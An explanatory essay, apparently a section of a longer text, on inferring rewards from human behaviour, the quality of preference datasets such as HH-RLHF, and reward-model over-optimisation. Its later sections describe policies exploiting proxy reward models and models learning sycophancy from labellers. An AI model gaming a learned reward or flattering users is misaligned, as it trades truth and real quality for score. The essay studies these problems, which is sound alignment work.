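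The inferred reward depends on the kind of randomness the researcher assumes. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. The path formula gives each route a third of the trips. If drivers instead choose at random at each junction, the separate route gets half the trips and the others a quarter each. A researcher who fitted the path formula to those trips would wrongly conclude that the drivers preferred the separate route by ln 2, or about 0.69 points.

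Even with the right kind of randomness, choices do not determine the scale of the reward. Let $b$ measure how reliably someone picks the better option, so that the chance of choosing tea over coffee is $\sigma(b \times \text{gap})$, where the gap is the difference in value. If a person picks tea 73% of the time, the gap could be 1 with $b = 1$, or 0.5 with $b = 2$. This ambiguity is harmless if $b$ is the same for every decision, because a wrong value of $b$ then only multiplies all rewards by the same number. But someone might choose drinks absent-mindedly, with $b = 0.5$, and films carefully, with $b = 2$. A 73% preference would then mean a gap of 2 between two drinks but only 0.5 between two films.

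When decisions follow one another, a further ambiguity remains, called potential shaping. If $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state, the reward

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

leads to the same behaviour as $r$ for any function $\Phi$ of the state. The discount rate $\gamma$ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 1$, for example, the new reward might pay a driver 5 points for entering the city centre and charge 5 for leaving it. This changes the total for every route between the same two places by the same amount, so the driver's choice stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to econometrics, where Magnac and Thesmar established it in 2002: an expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to such a potential.

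### Separating goals from mistakes

The tea drinker's choices also fit a gap of −1 with $b = -1$, which describes someone who prefers coffee but tends to pick the option they like less. This explanation sounds silly only because we already assume that people are roughly competent at getting what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including skill, forgetfulness and every bias. A planner $p$ and a reward $R$ explain a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. If the planner can be anything, any reward can explain any policy, because some planner turns that reward into that policy. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, since the planner may go wrong differently in each one.

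One example in the literature is a poker hand in which Alice has a full house and calls after Bob has been playing very confidently. She may want to win money and have calculated that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. These opposite rewards lead to the same action because they are paired with opposite beliefs about who has the better hand.

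When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference fails here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

1. Anyone with a planner and a reward that fit can run the planner on the reward to get the policy. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
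2. Some absurd pairs consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, so they are about as short as a fitting pair can be.
3. A sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to specify how much each bias distorts each decision. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to include the size of this effect, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

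The table lists the absurd pairs, with what a system would do if it maximised the reward in each.

| Planner | Reward | Result of maximising the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Acts the same way whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Anything at all |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, otherwise 0 | A copy of the person |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, otherwise 0 | Anything the person would not do |
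| The sensible planner, reversed | The sensible reward with its sign flipped | The opposite of what the person wants |

The last pair costs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that judgments of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, which suggests that a sensible pair contains information that the behaviour doesn't. The argument also depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single character. They reply that no reasonable language would be like this, but admit that nobody has settled what "reasonable" means. Simplicity still fails to identify the correct pair when it is measured by running time as well as length.

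Fairly weak assumptions about people rule out the absurd pairs. One is that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. This excludes the zero reward, under which nobody can do better than random, and the sign-flipped reward, under which the person does worse. Another is that the reward depends only on a short list of outcomes, such as travel time and cost. This usually excludes a reward for "whatever this person does", because such a reward can't usually be written in terms of those outcomes alone.

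These assumptions don't settle the cases that matter in practice. A driver who keeps taking a slow road past a lake may enjoy the view or may not know about the motorway. A developer needs a stronger assumption to decide between these two explanations, and several are available.

- Mistakes are random. Any consistent habit then counts as a preference, so the driver likes the lake.
- People make the same mistakes everywhere. The developer could ask drivers to reach a place as fast as possible, record how they go wrong, and correct for similar errors on other trips.
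- People can say what they want. The developer could ask the driver, and would have to trust the answer.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they define what counts as a mistake and behaviour alone can't confirm them. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. The theorem therefore leaves IRL possible, but requires the developer to supply a theory of human error.

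Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games, describes a version of this difficulty called the "easy goal inference problem". The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any possible sequence of observations. Christiano considers even this problem far from solved. Simple theories of how people make mistakes are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. The usual machine learning method of rewarding accurate predictions can't supply a better theory, because a model can predict someone's mistakes perfectly without identifying them as mistakes.

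### Slightly wrong assumptions about people

Any theory of human error a developer adopts will be partly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows how wrong the standard theories can be before the inferred reward leads to the wrong behaviour.

The assumption that people act optimally tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value, tolerates some. It still leads to the optimal policy if the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, even if the probabilities don't follow the formula. But if the reward must rank all policies correctly, and not only identify the best, the only part of the model that can be wrong is the reliability $b$. The maximum-entropy model tolerates more error than the optimality assumption but less than the Boltzmann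 model.

None of these models tolerates a mistake about the discount rate or about how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even an arbitrarily small mistake of this kind can leave the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. On a distance scale that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, the inferred and true rewards can be about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate had earlier presumed that small mistakes would leave the reward roughly right.

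If a bus is late half the time, a passenger's choices reveal only the average value of taking it, say 2 points. That average fits values of 4 for a punctual bus and 0 for a late one, but it also fits −998 for a punctual bus and 1,002 for a late one. If the bus is in fact late only 49% of the time, the first pair gives an average of 2.04 and the second gives −18. An error in the discount factor causes the same kind of problem. A potential of 1,000 that cancels out at a discount factor of 0.99 adds a net 10 points per visit at 0.98.

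Small errors in the observed frequencies can be just as damaging. Two people with very weak but opposite preferences both behave almost at random, so a slight error can reverse the inferred reward.

These are worst cases, and a reward of −998 for a punctual bus is implausible. A developer can exclude such rewards, but may also exclude the true one. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, studies rewards that are sparse (mostly zero) or low-rank (combinations of a few patterns). Mistakes about outcomes and discounting also matter less when a chatbot writes a single answer, since the developer knows exactly what adding a token does and can score the finished text without discounting. These mistakes matter more over a whole conversation, because what happens next depends on how the user replies.

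An observer can also infer the wrong preferences through more ordinary mistakes. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans discuss mistakes about what actions people could have taken, what they knew and what they were planning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, an observer may infer that they enjoy resetting it.

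Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. After Alice had waited six days, a standard model with random errors gave a very high probability that she didn't care about the task. When she finished it, the model could explain the whole sequence only as noise, and its estimate returned roughly to its starting point. A second model, which allowed for people giving too much weight to immediate costs, never gave a high probability that she didn't care. It did better because Steinhardt and Evans already knew about procrastination and had included it.

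Testing predictions often won't expose an error like this. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve a goal on day 100. A model in which the person likes boring work will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors in the details would make it less accurate than the wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans add that internet companies mostly hold short records of many people, which rarely show a long plan from start to finish. Even a long record usually covers only what the person did online, so it might include months of reading course notes but omit the exam.

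### The reward behind an expert's answers

When a language model answers a single prompt, the formula that DPO uses for a policy's reward also gives the reward behind an expert's behaviour. With the expert's policy $\pi_E$ in place of the trained one, it is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

This holds if the expert's answers maximise expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. To see why, let $\pi^*$ be the reference distribution reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, so that $r$ equals $\beta \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

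$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is best when the divergence is zero, which happens only if $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and therefore the expert's.

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is an unknown constant for each prompt. Suppose a doctor answering a question about a painkiller asks about other medicines 60% of the time and names a dose straight away 20% of the time, while the reference model does so 6% and 40% of the time. If we treat each of these as a single response and set $\beta = 0.1$, asking scores 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23 and naming a dose scores 0.1 × ln 0.5 ≈ −0.07, each plus the same constant.

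*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves a similar result without a reference model, showing that the logarithm of the expert's own policy is one valid reward. This corresponds to setting $\beta = 1$ in the formula above and using a reference that makes all responses equally likely. If a developer scores each token separately, there is one unknown number for each partial text instead of one for each prompt. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for sequences of decisions in general, that potential shaping is the only remaining ambiguity along the paths the expert takes.

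The derivation assumes that the probability of each of the expert's answers rises with its reward exactly as the formula specifies. This would be true if the expert were a chatbot trained to the optimum with a KL penalty. A human doctor's answers don't come from training a language model in this way, so for people the formula is at best an approximation.

The developer also has to know $\beta$ and the reference model. A wrong $\beta$ only rescales the differences between answers, but a wrong reference can change their order, because the reference determines which of the expert's habits count as preferences. If the reference model already asked about other medicines 60% of the time, the doctor's habit of asking would score 0 instead of 0.23. If the doctor uses British spelling and the reference model uses American, British spelling gets a reward even if nobody cares about it.

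Pukdee and colleagues showed that if the winners and losers in preference pairs are drawn independently from two distributions, the Bradley-Terry score is the log ratio of those distributions. When the winners are the expert's answers and the losers are the reference model's, this score equals the reward above divided by $\beta$, up to a constant for each prompt. Adversarial training methods estimate the same ratio with a discriminator.

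Labelled preference pairs can cover answers that demonstrations don't. A good doctor will almost never recommend ten times the safe dose or insult a patient. Ten thousand demonstrations may contain neither, so they can't show which is worse, but a labeller who sees both answers can tell immediately. This matters because a policy in training produces many bad answers, and the reward model has to rank them.

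### Comparisons as one kind of behaviour

A label on a preference pair is itself something a person did. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this to put comparisons, demonstrations and several other kinds of behaviour into one formula. They treat each as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{b\,r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{b\,r(c')}}.$$

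With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model, and when the options are all the possible paths, it is the model Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi drivers. Other behaviour fits the model once the researcher specifies the options and what each one leads to. Someone who switches off a robot chooses between the robot staying where it is and carrying on with what it was about to do. Someone who improves a robot's movement chooses between the original and the improved version, just as a user who rewrites a chatbot's draft chooses between the draft and the rewrite.

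Preference pairs and demonstrations share a formula and therefore its ambiguities. Adding a constant to the reward of every option leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and the data determine only the product of $b$ and the reward. Separating goals from mistakes is also a problem with pairs. A labeller who keeps choosing the longer answer may value detail or may mistake length for quality, and the labels are the same in both cases.

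Pairs do have the advantage that the developer knows what the options were, whereas with a demonstration the developer has to guess. For example, a doctor with two minutes between patients writes the best short answer she can, and a developer who assumes she could have written a long one will wrongly infer that she prefers short answers. Skalse and Abate cite earlier research in which wrong guesses about the options were sometimes catastrophic. A labeller also doesn't have to plan or carry out anything, so pairs avoid many of the mistakes that complicate demonstrations, though not mistakes of judgment.

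A demonstration can carry more information than a comparison. Choosing one response out of 1,024 can convey up to 10 bits, while choosing between two conveys at most 1. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated robot request whichever kind of feedback would be most informative, demonstrations were best at the start, when it had little information about the reward, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning.

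Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of behaviour by multiplying the probabilities, with a separate $b$ for each kind. The unknown scale is then no longer harmless, because if a developer sets $b$ too high for demonstrations and too low for comparisons, the demonstrations will have too much influence wherever the two conflict.

### Going beyond the demonstrator

IRL can guarantee a policy that earns as much reward as the demonstrator without recovering the true reward. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, any policy with the same average features as the demonstrator earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. Ziebart and colleagues rely on this guarantee. It covers only equal reward, so it gives no assurance that a policy can do better than the demonstrator.

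The formula for an expert's answers has a similar limit. If a developer recovers the reward and then trains a policy with the same reference model and the same $\beta$, the best possible policy is the expert's own. To get a different policy, the developer has to change something, most obviously by optimising harder.

Suppose an expert picks the better of two answers 73% of the time, and the reference model picks each answer half the time. Halving $\beta$ squares the expert's odds, so the new policy picks the better answer 88% of the time. This improves on the expert because the expert's errors were random. But if a doctor prescribes antibiotics for viral infections 73% of the time, the same procedure produces a policy that does so 88% of the time. Christiano concludes that the model of human error is "the main affair", because it determines which parts of the expert's behaviour a system should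 discard. With only a perfectly accurate model of what the expert does, the system would just imitate the expert.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Beyond Imitation* that a recovered reward can be useful. They prove that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a special case of an IRL method, so an SFT model contains a reward for each token. They extracted this reward by comparing the model with a baseline, then used it for further training with reinforcement learning. The new models consistently outperformed the SFT models on instruction-following benchmarks. This doesn't show that the new models outperformed the demonstrators, because an SFT model copies the demonstrators imperfectly and can improve by copying them better.

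A reward can also help in situations that the demonstrator never faced. Given the taxi drivers' preferences and a map, a computer can plan a route between two places that none of them had driven between, or use traffic reports that they didn't have. This works if the reward captures what the drivers cared about and not just what they did on familiar roads. Skalse and Abate prove that, without restrictions on the reward, none of the standard models can guarantee this when the consequences of actions change.

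A system trained on preference pairs can learn to do things that people can't do themselves, as the simulated robot did when it learned to backflip. The labellers' ability to judge a backflip, rather than perform one, limited what the robot could learn.

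## What audits of preference datasets have found

How well labellers judge in practice matters if their judgement limits what a reward model can learn. Auditors are mostly limited to public datasets because leading companies keep their preference pairs private. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody had released an open model with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

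### Who labelled the main datasets

Not all of the best-known datasets contain human judgments.

| Dataset | Size | Who judged the responses |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs | Crowd workers |
| UltraFeedback | About 64,000 prompts, with responses from various models | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer (NVIDIA) | About 37,000 responses | People |
| HelpSteer2 (NVIDIA) | About 20,000 training responses | People |
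| SynPref-40M (Skywork AI) | 40 million pairs | People for a small part, AI models for most |

For HH-RLHF, crowd workers talked to Anthropic's models and chose between two responses. For the harmlessness pairs, they wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming), as *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains. Red-teamers picked the more harmful response, so the other one counts as preferred, according to Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic told workers that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It judged workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not by whether their choices agreed with other workers'. The workers marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but Anthropic trained its reward model only on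 which response was preferred.

GPT-4 scored every response in UltraFeedback, so the dataset contains no human preferences. Developers typically make pairs by taking the highest-scoring response and a random lower-scoring one. A reward model trained on these pairs learns GPT-4's preferences, which may not match people's. For HelpSteer, people rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA later released human comparisons as well, in HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference.

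Other datasets use votes. Stanford's SHP takes them from Reddit. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that SHP counts one comment as preferred to another only if it got more votes without having been visible for longer. This keeps older comments from winning just because more people had seen them. Arena's visitors can also declare a tie, which forced-choice datasets don't allow.

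SynPref-40M is the largest recent open collection of preference pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe gathering the pairs from more than 40 public sources and checking the labels in two stages.

1. People checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. A reward model trained on the AI labels took a test on the human ones, and its mistakes determined which pairs to label next. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.
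2. For the remaining tens of millions, reward models from the first stage checked whether the original labels looked right, and language models judged many of the doubtful cases. No people took part.

About 26 million pairs remained. Even the human labels involved some AI, because annotators could consult search engines and AI assistants as long as they made the final decision themselves.

### How often labellers agree

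InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues had chosen them with a screening test, but a second group who took no such test agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. In the earlier summarisation project, OpenAI's own researchers agreed on 73% of comparisons, so careless contractors alone don't explain the modest figure.

Harder tasks can produce less agreement. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked long research reports written by AI systems. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing their rankings. Some annotators had probably missed things that others noticed, though people also give way to confident colleagues.

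An agreement rate doesn't show how many labels are wrong. Suppose every pair has a correct answer, and each labeller independently finds it with probability $p$. The chance that two labellers agree is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which is 73% if $p$ is about 84%. Roughly one label in six would then be wrong. But 73% agreement would also result if everyone agreed on 46% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 54% because the responses were equally good. No label would be wrong in that case. A third possibility is that 84% of people really prefer one response in each pair and 16% really prefer the other.

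*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines whether each person in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, gave consistent scores on similar prompts. It counts a difference of 15 points or more as a conflict. The median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts, and the median PluriHarms annotator on about a third. Differences in taste between people can't explain these conflicts, because each comparison involves only one person. However, some of the conflicts may be reasonable, since similar prompts aren't identical.

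People's judgments may also change with their circumstances, such as when they are tired. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing datasets for these changes, which could distort many labels in the same direction.

Instructions can cause disagreement too. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to prioritise helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A labeller who followed both sets of instructions could therefore prefer one response to a harmful request in training and a different one in evaluation.

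Ouyang and colleagues also tested how much the differences between their contractors mattered. They split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of those four groups with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of the remaining group with 69.6% accuracy, so most of what they learned applied to the other contractors too. The result might not hold for the general public, because all the contractors had passed the same screening test.

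If a dataset keeps only one label per pair, an auditor can't see disagreement about which response is better. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four datasets that keep several labels per pair: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. A developer can use these labels to at least tell a narrow win from a unanimous one. This matters because a single score cannot serve people with opposite tastes.

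### How many labels are wrong

Estimates of the share of questionable labels in HH-RLHF range from 15% to 39%, mainly because auditors have counted different things. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, had AI judges look for faulty labels. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, compared the labels with the scores of a reward model trained on them. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that look inconsistent with the rest of the data.

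| Estimate | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Random training pairs whose label an AI judge considered faulty | Song and colleagues |
| 18% | Random test pairs whose label an AI judge considered faulty | Song and colleagues |
| 26% | Pairs where the reward model scored the rejected response higher | Revel and colleagues |
| 37% | Test pairs where language models preferred the rejected response | Song and colleagues |
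| 39% | Items that Cleanlab flagged | Pan and colleagues |

The 39% is probably not an error rate for pairs. Pan and colleagues counted 321,600 items in HH-RLHF, exactly twice its number of training pairs, so they seem to have treated each response as a separate item labelled good or bad. A rejected response may be good but still worse than the alternative, so Cleanlab could flag its "bad" label even though the labeller chose correctly. The same problem may affect the 48% they report for SHP.

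Their estimates for datasets with ratings were much lower, at 3.6% for HelpSteer and 6.1% for UltraFeedback. The method suits these datasets better because a rating describes a single response. But a program that looks for inconsistency will miss mistakes that labellers make consistently.

Song and colleagues at Google wanted to find faulty labels without having an AI judge read every pair. They measured the probability a language model gave the human's choice, and how much this changed after they showed the model a labelled pair with a similar prompt. They flagged the 5% of training pairs where the change was most unusual, in either direction. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that most contradicted it.

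Gemini judged the label to be at fault in 32% of flagged pairs, compared with 15% of random pairs. Some of the faulty labels ranked harmful instructions above a safe refusal. A red-teamer who forgot to pick the more harmful response would have produced this kind of error, but so would a careless worker or one with a different idea of harm.

Song and colleagues gave the flagged test pairs to three AI judges, Gemini, Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick, which all reached the same verdict on only 48% of them. Gemini judged 191 labels wrong. At least two judges agreed that a label was wrong in 118 cases, and all three agreed in 38. The judges differed mainly in how sure they had to be before calling a label wrong, so the estimates of 15% and 18% would probably change with a different judge. Song and colleagues collected no new human labels to resolve the disagreements.

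Checking labels with a reward model is even less reliable. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, scored the responses in five public datasets with an existing reward model, FsfairX. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, its scores matched only 70–80% of the labels. They matched more often in the fifth, a dataset of code, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot. The mismatches may be wrong labels, mistakes by the reward model, or pairs in which neither response is clearly better.

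### What labellers reward besides quality

Labellers can also share biases that push their errors in the same direction. According to Lambert, they favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting, and answers that open well. They also reward sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth. Length and formatting biases are fairly easy to measure and correct, as OpenAI did for length in its summarisation project. Sycophancy is harder to correct because it reflects a human weakness that labelling instructions often don't mention.

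One possible remedy for sycophancy is to have someone other than the prompt's writer judge the responses, since the writer is usually the one a response flatters. Lambert says a question from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, inspired this idea. But it is hard to use in a long conversation, because the writer has to wait for someone else to choose a response before continuing.

Many reward models have learned to favour style over substance. RM-Bench, which Liu and colleagues used, tests models on pairs of better and worse answers written in different styles. One of Skywork's earlier reward models identified the better answer 89% of the time when that answer had the more appealing style, but only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, when the worse answer did. A newer Skywork model, trained on the 26 million checked pairs, scored 97% and 87% respectively on these two kinds of pairs.

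SEAL examined which features of a text a reward model learns to reward. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label every text in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two were the intended ones, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, which they call spoiler features, included eloquence and positive sentiment. For two small open-source reward models, only one of which was trained on HH-RLHF, they then estimated how many points each feature added to a response's score with the prompt and the other features held constant.

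Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points in the model trained without HH-RLHF and raised it by 2.09 points in the model trained with it. Eloquence raised the score by 1.40 points without HH-RLHF and by 0.81 with it. Training on the dataset seems to have weakened, but not removed, a preference for eloquence that came from elsewhere. Rewriting texts in a more positive tone made the reward model disagree with the human labels more often.

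Revel and colleagues think noisy labels partly explain the 26% of pairs on which the reward model disagreed with people. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but on only 34% of those both got wrong. This fits their explanation, but it would also happen if language models tend to favour the same responses as each other, and people favour different ones.

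Raters can also miss factual errors in fluent writing. In HelpSteer2, Song and colleagues looked for responses with full marks for helpfulness that closely resembled a response with very low marks. Their method selected 70 such pairs. Gemini found the same flaw in both responses in 18 of them, compared with 4 of 70 randomly sampled pairs. The flaws included invented citations and wrong dates. Song and colleagues suggest that the raters preferred fluent, well-formatted text and didn't notice that parts of it were made up.

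### The people who rate ChatGPT's answers

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article on the technology site 404 Media, describes part of how OpenAI now collects ratings, drawing on instruction guides, internal messages and the rating system itself. Hundreds of contractors read real users' conversations with ChatGPT, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. The guides tell them to reward answers that are accurate and "appropriately warm". OpenAI also uses their ratings to try to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, a known leaning, and less likely to present itself as human.

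The contractors don't see usernames, but some of the conversations contain personal information. The rating system sometimes also shows a summary of the user's earlier requests to ChatGPT, which can include where the person lives. OpenAI told Cox that a filter removes personal details first, but acknowledged that some get through. One person who works with the conversations doubted that users know people are reading them. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep their messages private. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers.

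A second article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), is about contractors who let AI do their work. According to one internal document, some projects have more than 10,000 contractors. Under the rules in another, reviewers who check other contractors' work may not use AI, including Grammarly and translation tools. They also may not use AI detectors, which are described as unreliable. They have to look for patterns instead, and must not tell the people they check what made them suspicious.

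The evidence on how often contractors break the rules is less certain because it comes from anonymous interviews. One contractor told Cox that people use AI "all the time" and often lose their jobs for it. Another admitted using it and shared an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which hires some of the contractors, said that it forbids the use of language models and removes anyone it catches. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies described choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst, but doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters.

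The doubt may be justified for a single saboteur. Contractors' use of AI could do more harm, because those who consult the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes. Their labels would also look more consistent, so a high agreement rate could be a sign of worse data.

### Whether wrong labels matter

Random labelling errors partly cancel out. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 73% of the time, and 15% of the labels then get flipped at random. A still wins 66% of the recorded comparisons, though the difference between the fitted scores falls from about 1 to 0.67. More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't restore the original difference. If labellers systematically mistake length for quality, however, more labels only make the reward model fit that bias more precisely.

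Song and colleagues found signs of this cancelling when they trained a model with DPO on all of HH-RLHF. The trained model agreed with the labels on 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of pairs whose labels Gemini considered faulty, even though it had trained on both. It had largely learned the opposite of the faulty labels from the rest of the data.

Correcting the labels made little difference. Song and colleagues flipped 2,890 labels and deleted 974 pairs, together about 2% of the dataset, and retrained from scratch. Accuracy on the original test set rose from 68.5% to 69.0%. On 142 test pairs with reversed labels, the best cleaned version scored 3.5 points higher than the original, or only five more correct answers. Each version was trained only once, so part of the gain may be luck.

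Pan and colleagues deliberately flipped some labels, then trained reward models with a method that ignores labels that conflict with those of similar texts. When they raised the share of flipped labels from 5% to 20%, the share of variation in the true labels that the reward model explained fell from 47% to 46% on UltraFeedback, and from 38% to 31% on HelpSteer. The flips were random, so the test does not show how well the method handles biases that labellers share.

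Liu and colleagues found much larger benefits from checking labels. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to their training data did not improve their initial reward model, while adding checked pairs kept improving it. About 290,000 pairs from an early version of the checked dataset were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion. Reversing the labels on some of the discarded pairs and adding them back helped further, so many of those labels were probably wrong.

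In a test on one round of data, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. Giving them written guidance for each pair increased the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and AI assistants increased it to 3.2. Labellers may therefore make many of their mistakes because they lack the time or the means to check an answer. Banning AI tools keeps labels independent of AI, but it may also remove some of the help that improved Skywork's labels.

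Filtering can also shrink a dataset without making it worse. Djuhera and colleagues selected the best pairs from their five datasets, using both prompt quality and the reward model's scores. Models trained with DPO on the combined selection did better on key benchmarks than models trained on the best single dataset, which was larger. Filtering by either signal alone was not enough. Because they selected by topic and quality as well as by label, the gain doesn't show how much harm the wrong labels had done.

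Most of these tests measure how well a reward model ranks responses that someone else has written and labelled. Liu and colleagues found that raising a reward model's score on RewardBench, a popular test of this kind, from about 80 to over 90 didn't reliably improve its scores on other benchmarks. Auditing the labels is an even weaker way to predict how a trained policy will behave, because the policy may exploit a mistake that affects only one pair in a thousand.

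## What happens when models are trained against rewards learned from pairs

It is expensive to have people check whether training has improved a policy's responses, because each version of the policy needs many new judgments. Most experiments therefore use a large reward model instead and treat its scores as the truth.

### How over-optimisation happens

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

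1. They chose InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model, whose score defined how good a response was.
2. A policy wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher. This gave 100,000 labelled pairs.
3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs.
4. They optimised a policy against a proxy, using either best-of-N or RL, and had the gold model score the results.

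As optimisation continued, the proxy's scores kept rising. The gold scores rose at first, then peaked and fell.

Two formulas describe the gold scores. Both use a distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-N the divergence is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, so picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a distance of about 2.4. The gain in gold score is

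$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants depend on the method and the proxy. A higher $\alpha$ means a larger initial gain, and a higher $\beta$ means an earlier decline. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, best-of-N would peak at a distance of 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, with a gain of 1.25. Drawing more samples than that would make the chosen response worse on average. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it later predicted results up to N = 60,000.

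Larger proxies and more pairs both improved the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Using four times as many pairs helped substantially, but going over the same pairs four times did not. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes, of which two matter most here. The first is noise. A response can score highest because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, and optimisation selects for both. If true quality and the proxy's error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, only half of any rise in the proxy score is real. Noise of this kind slows progress but can't reverse it. The second cause, which accounts for most of the decline, is that the policy moves away from the kind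 of text the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

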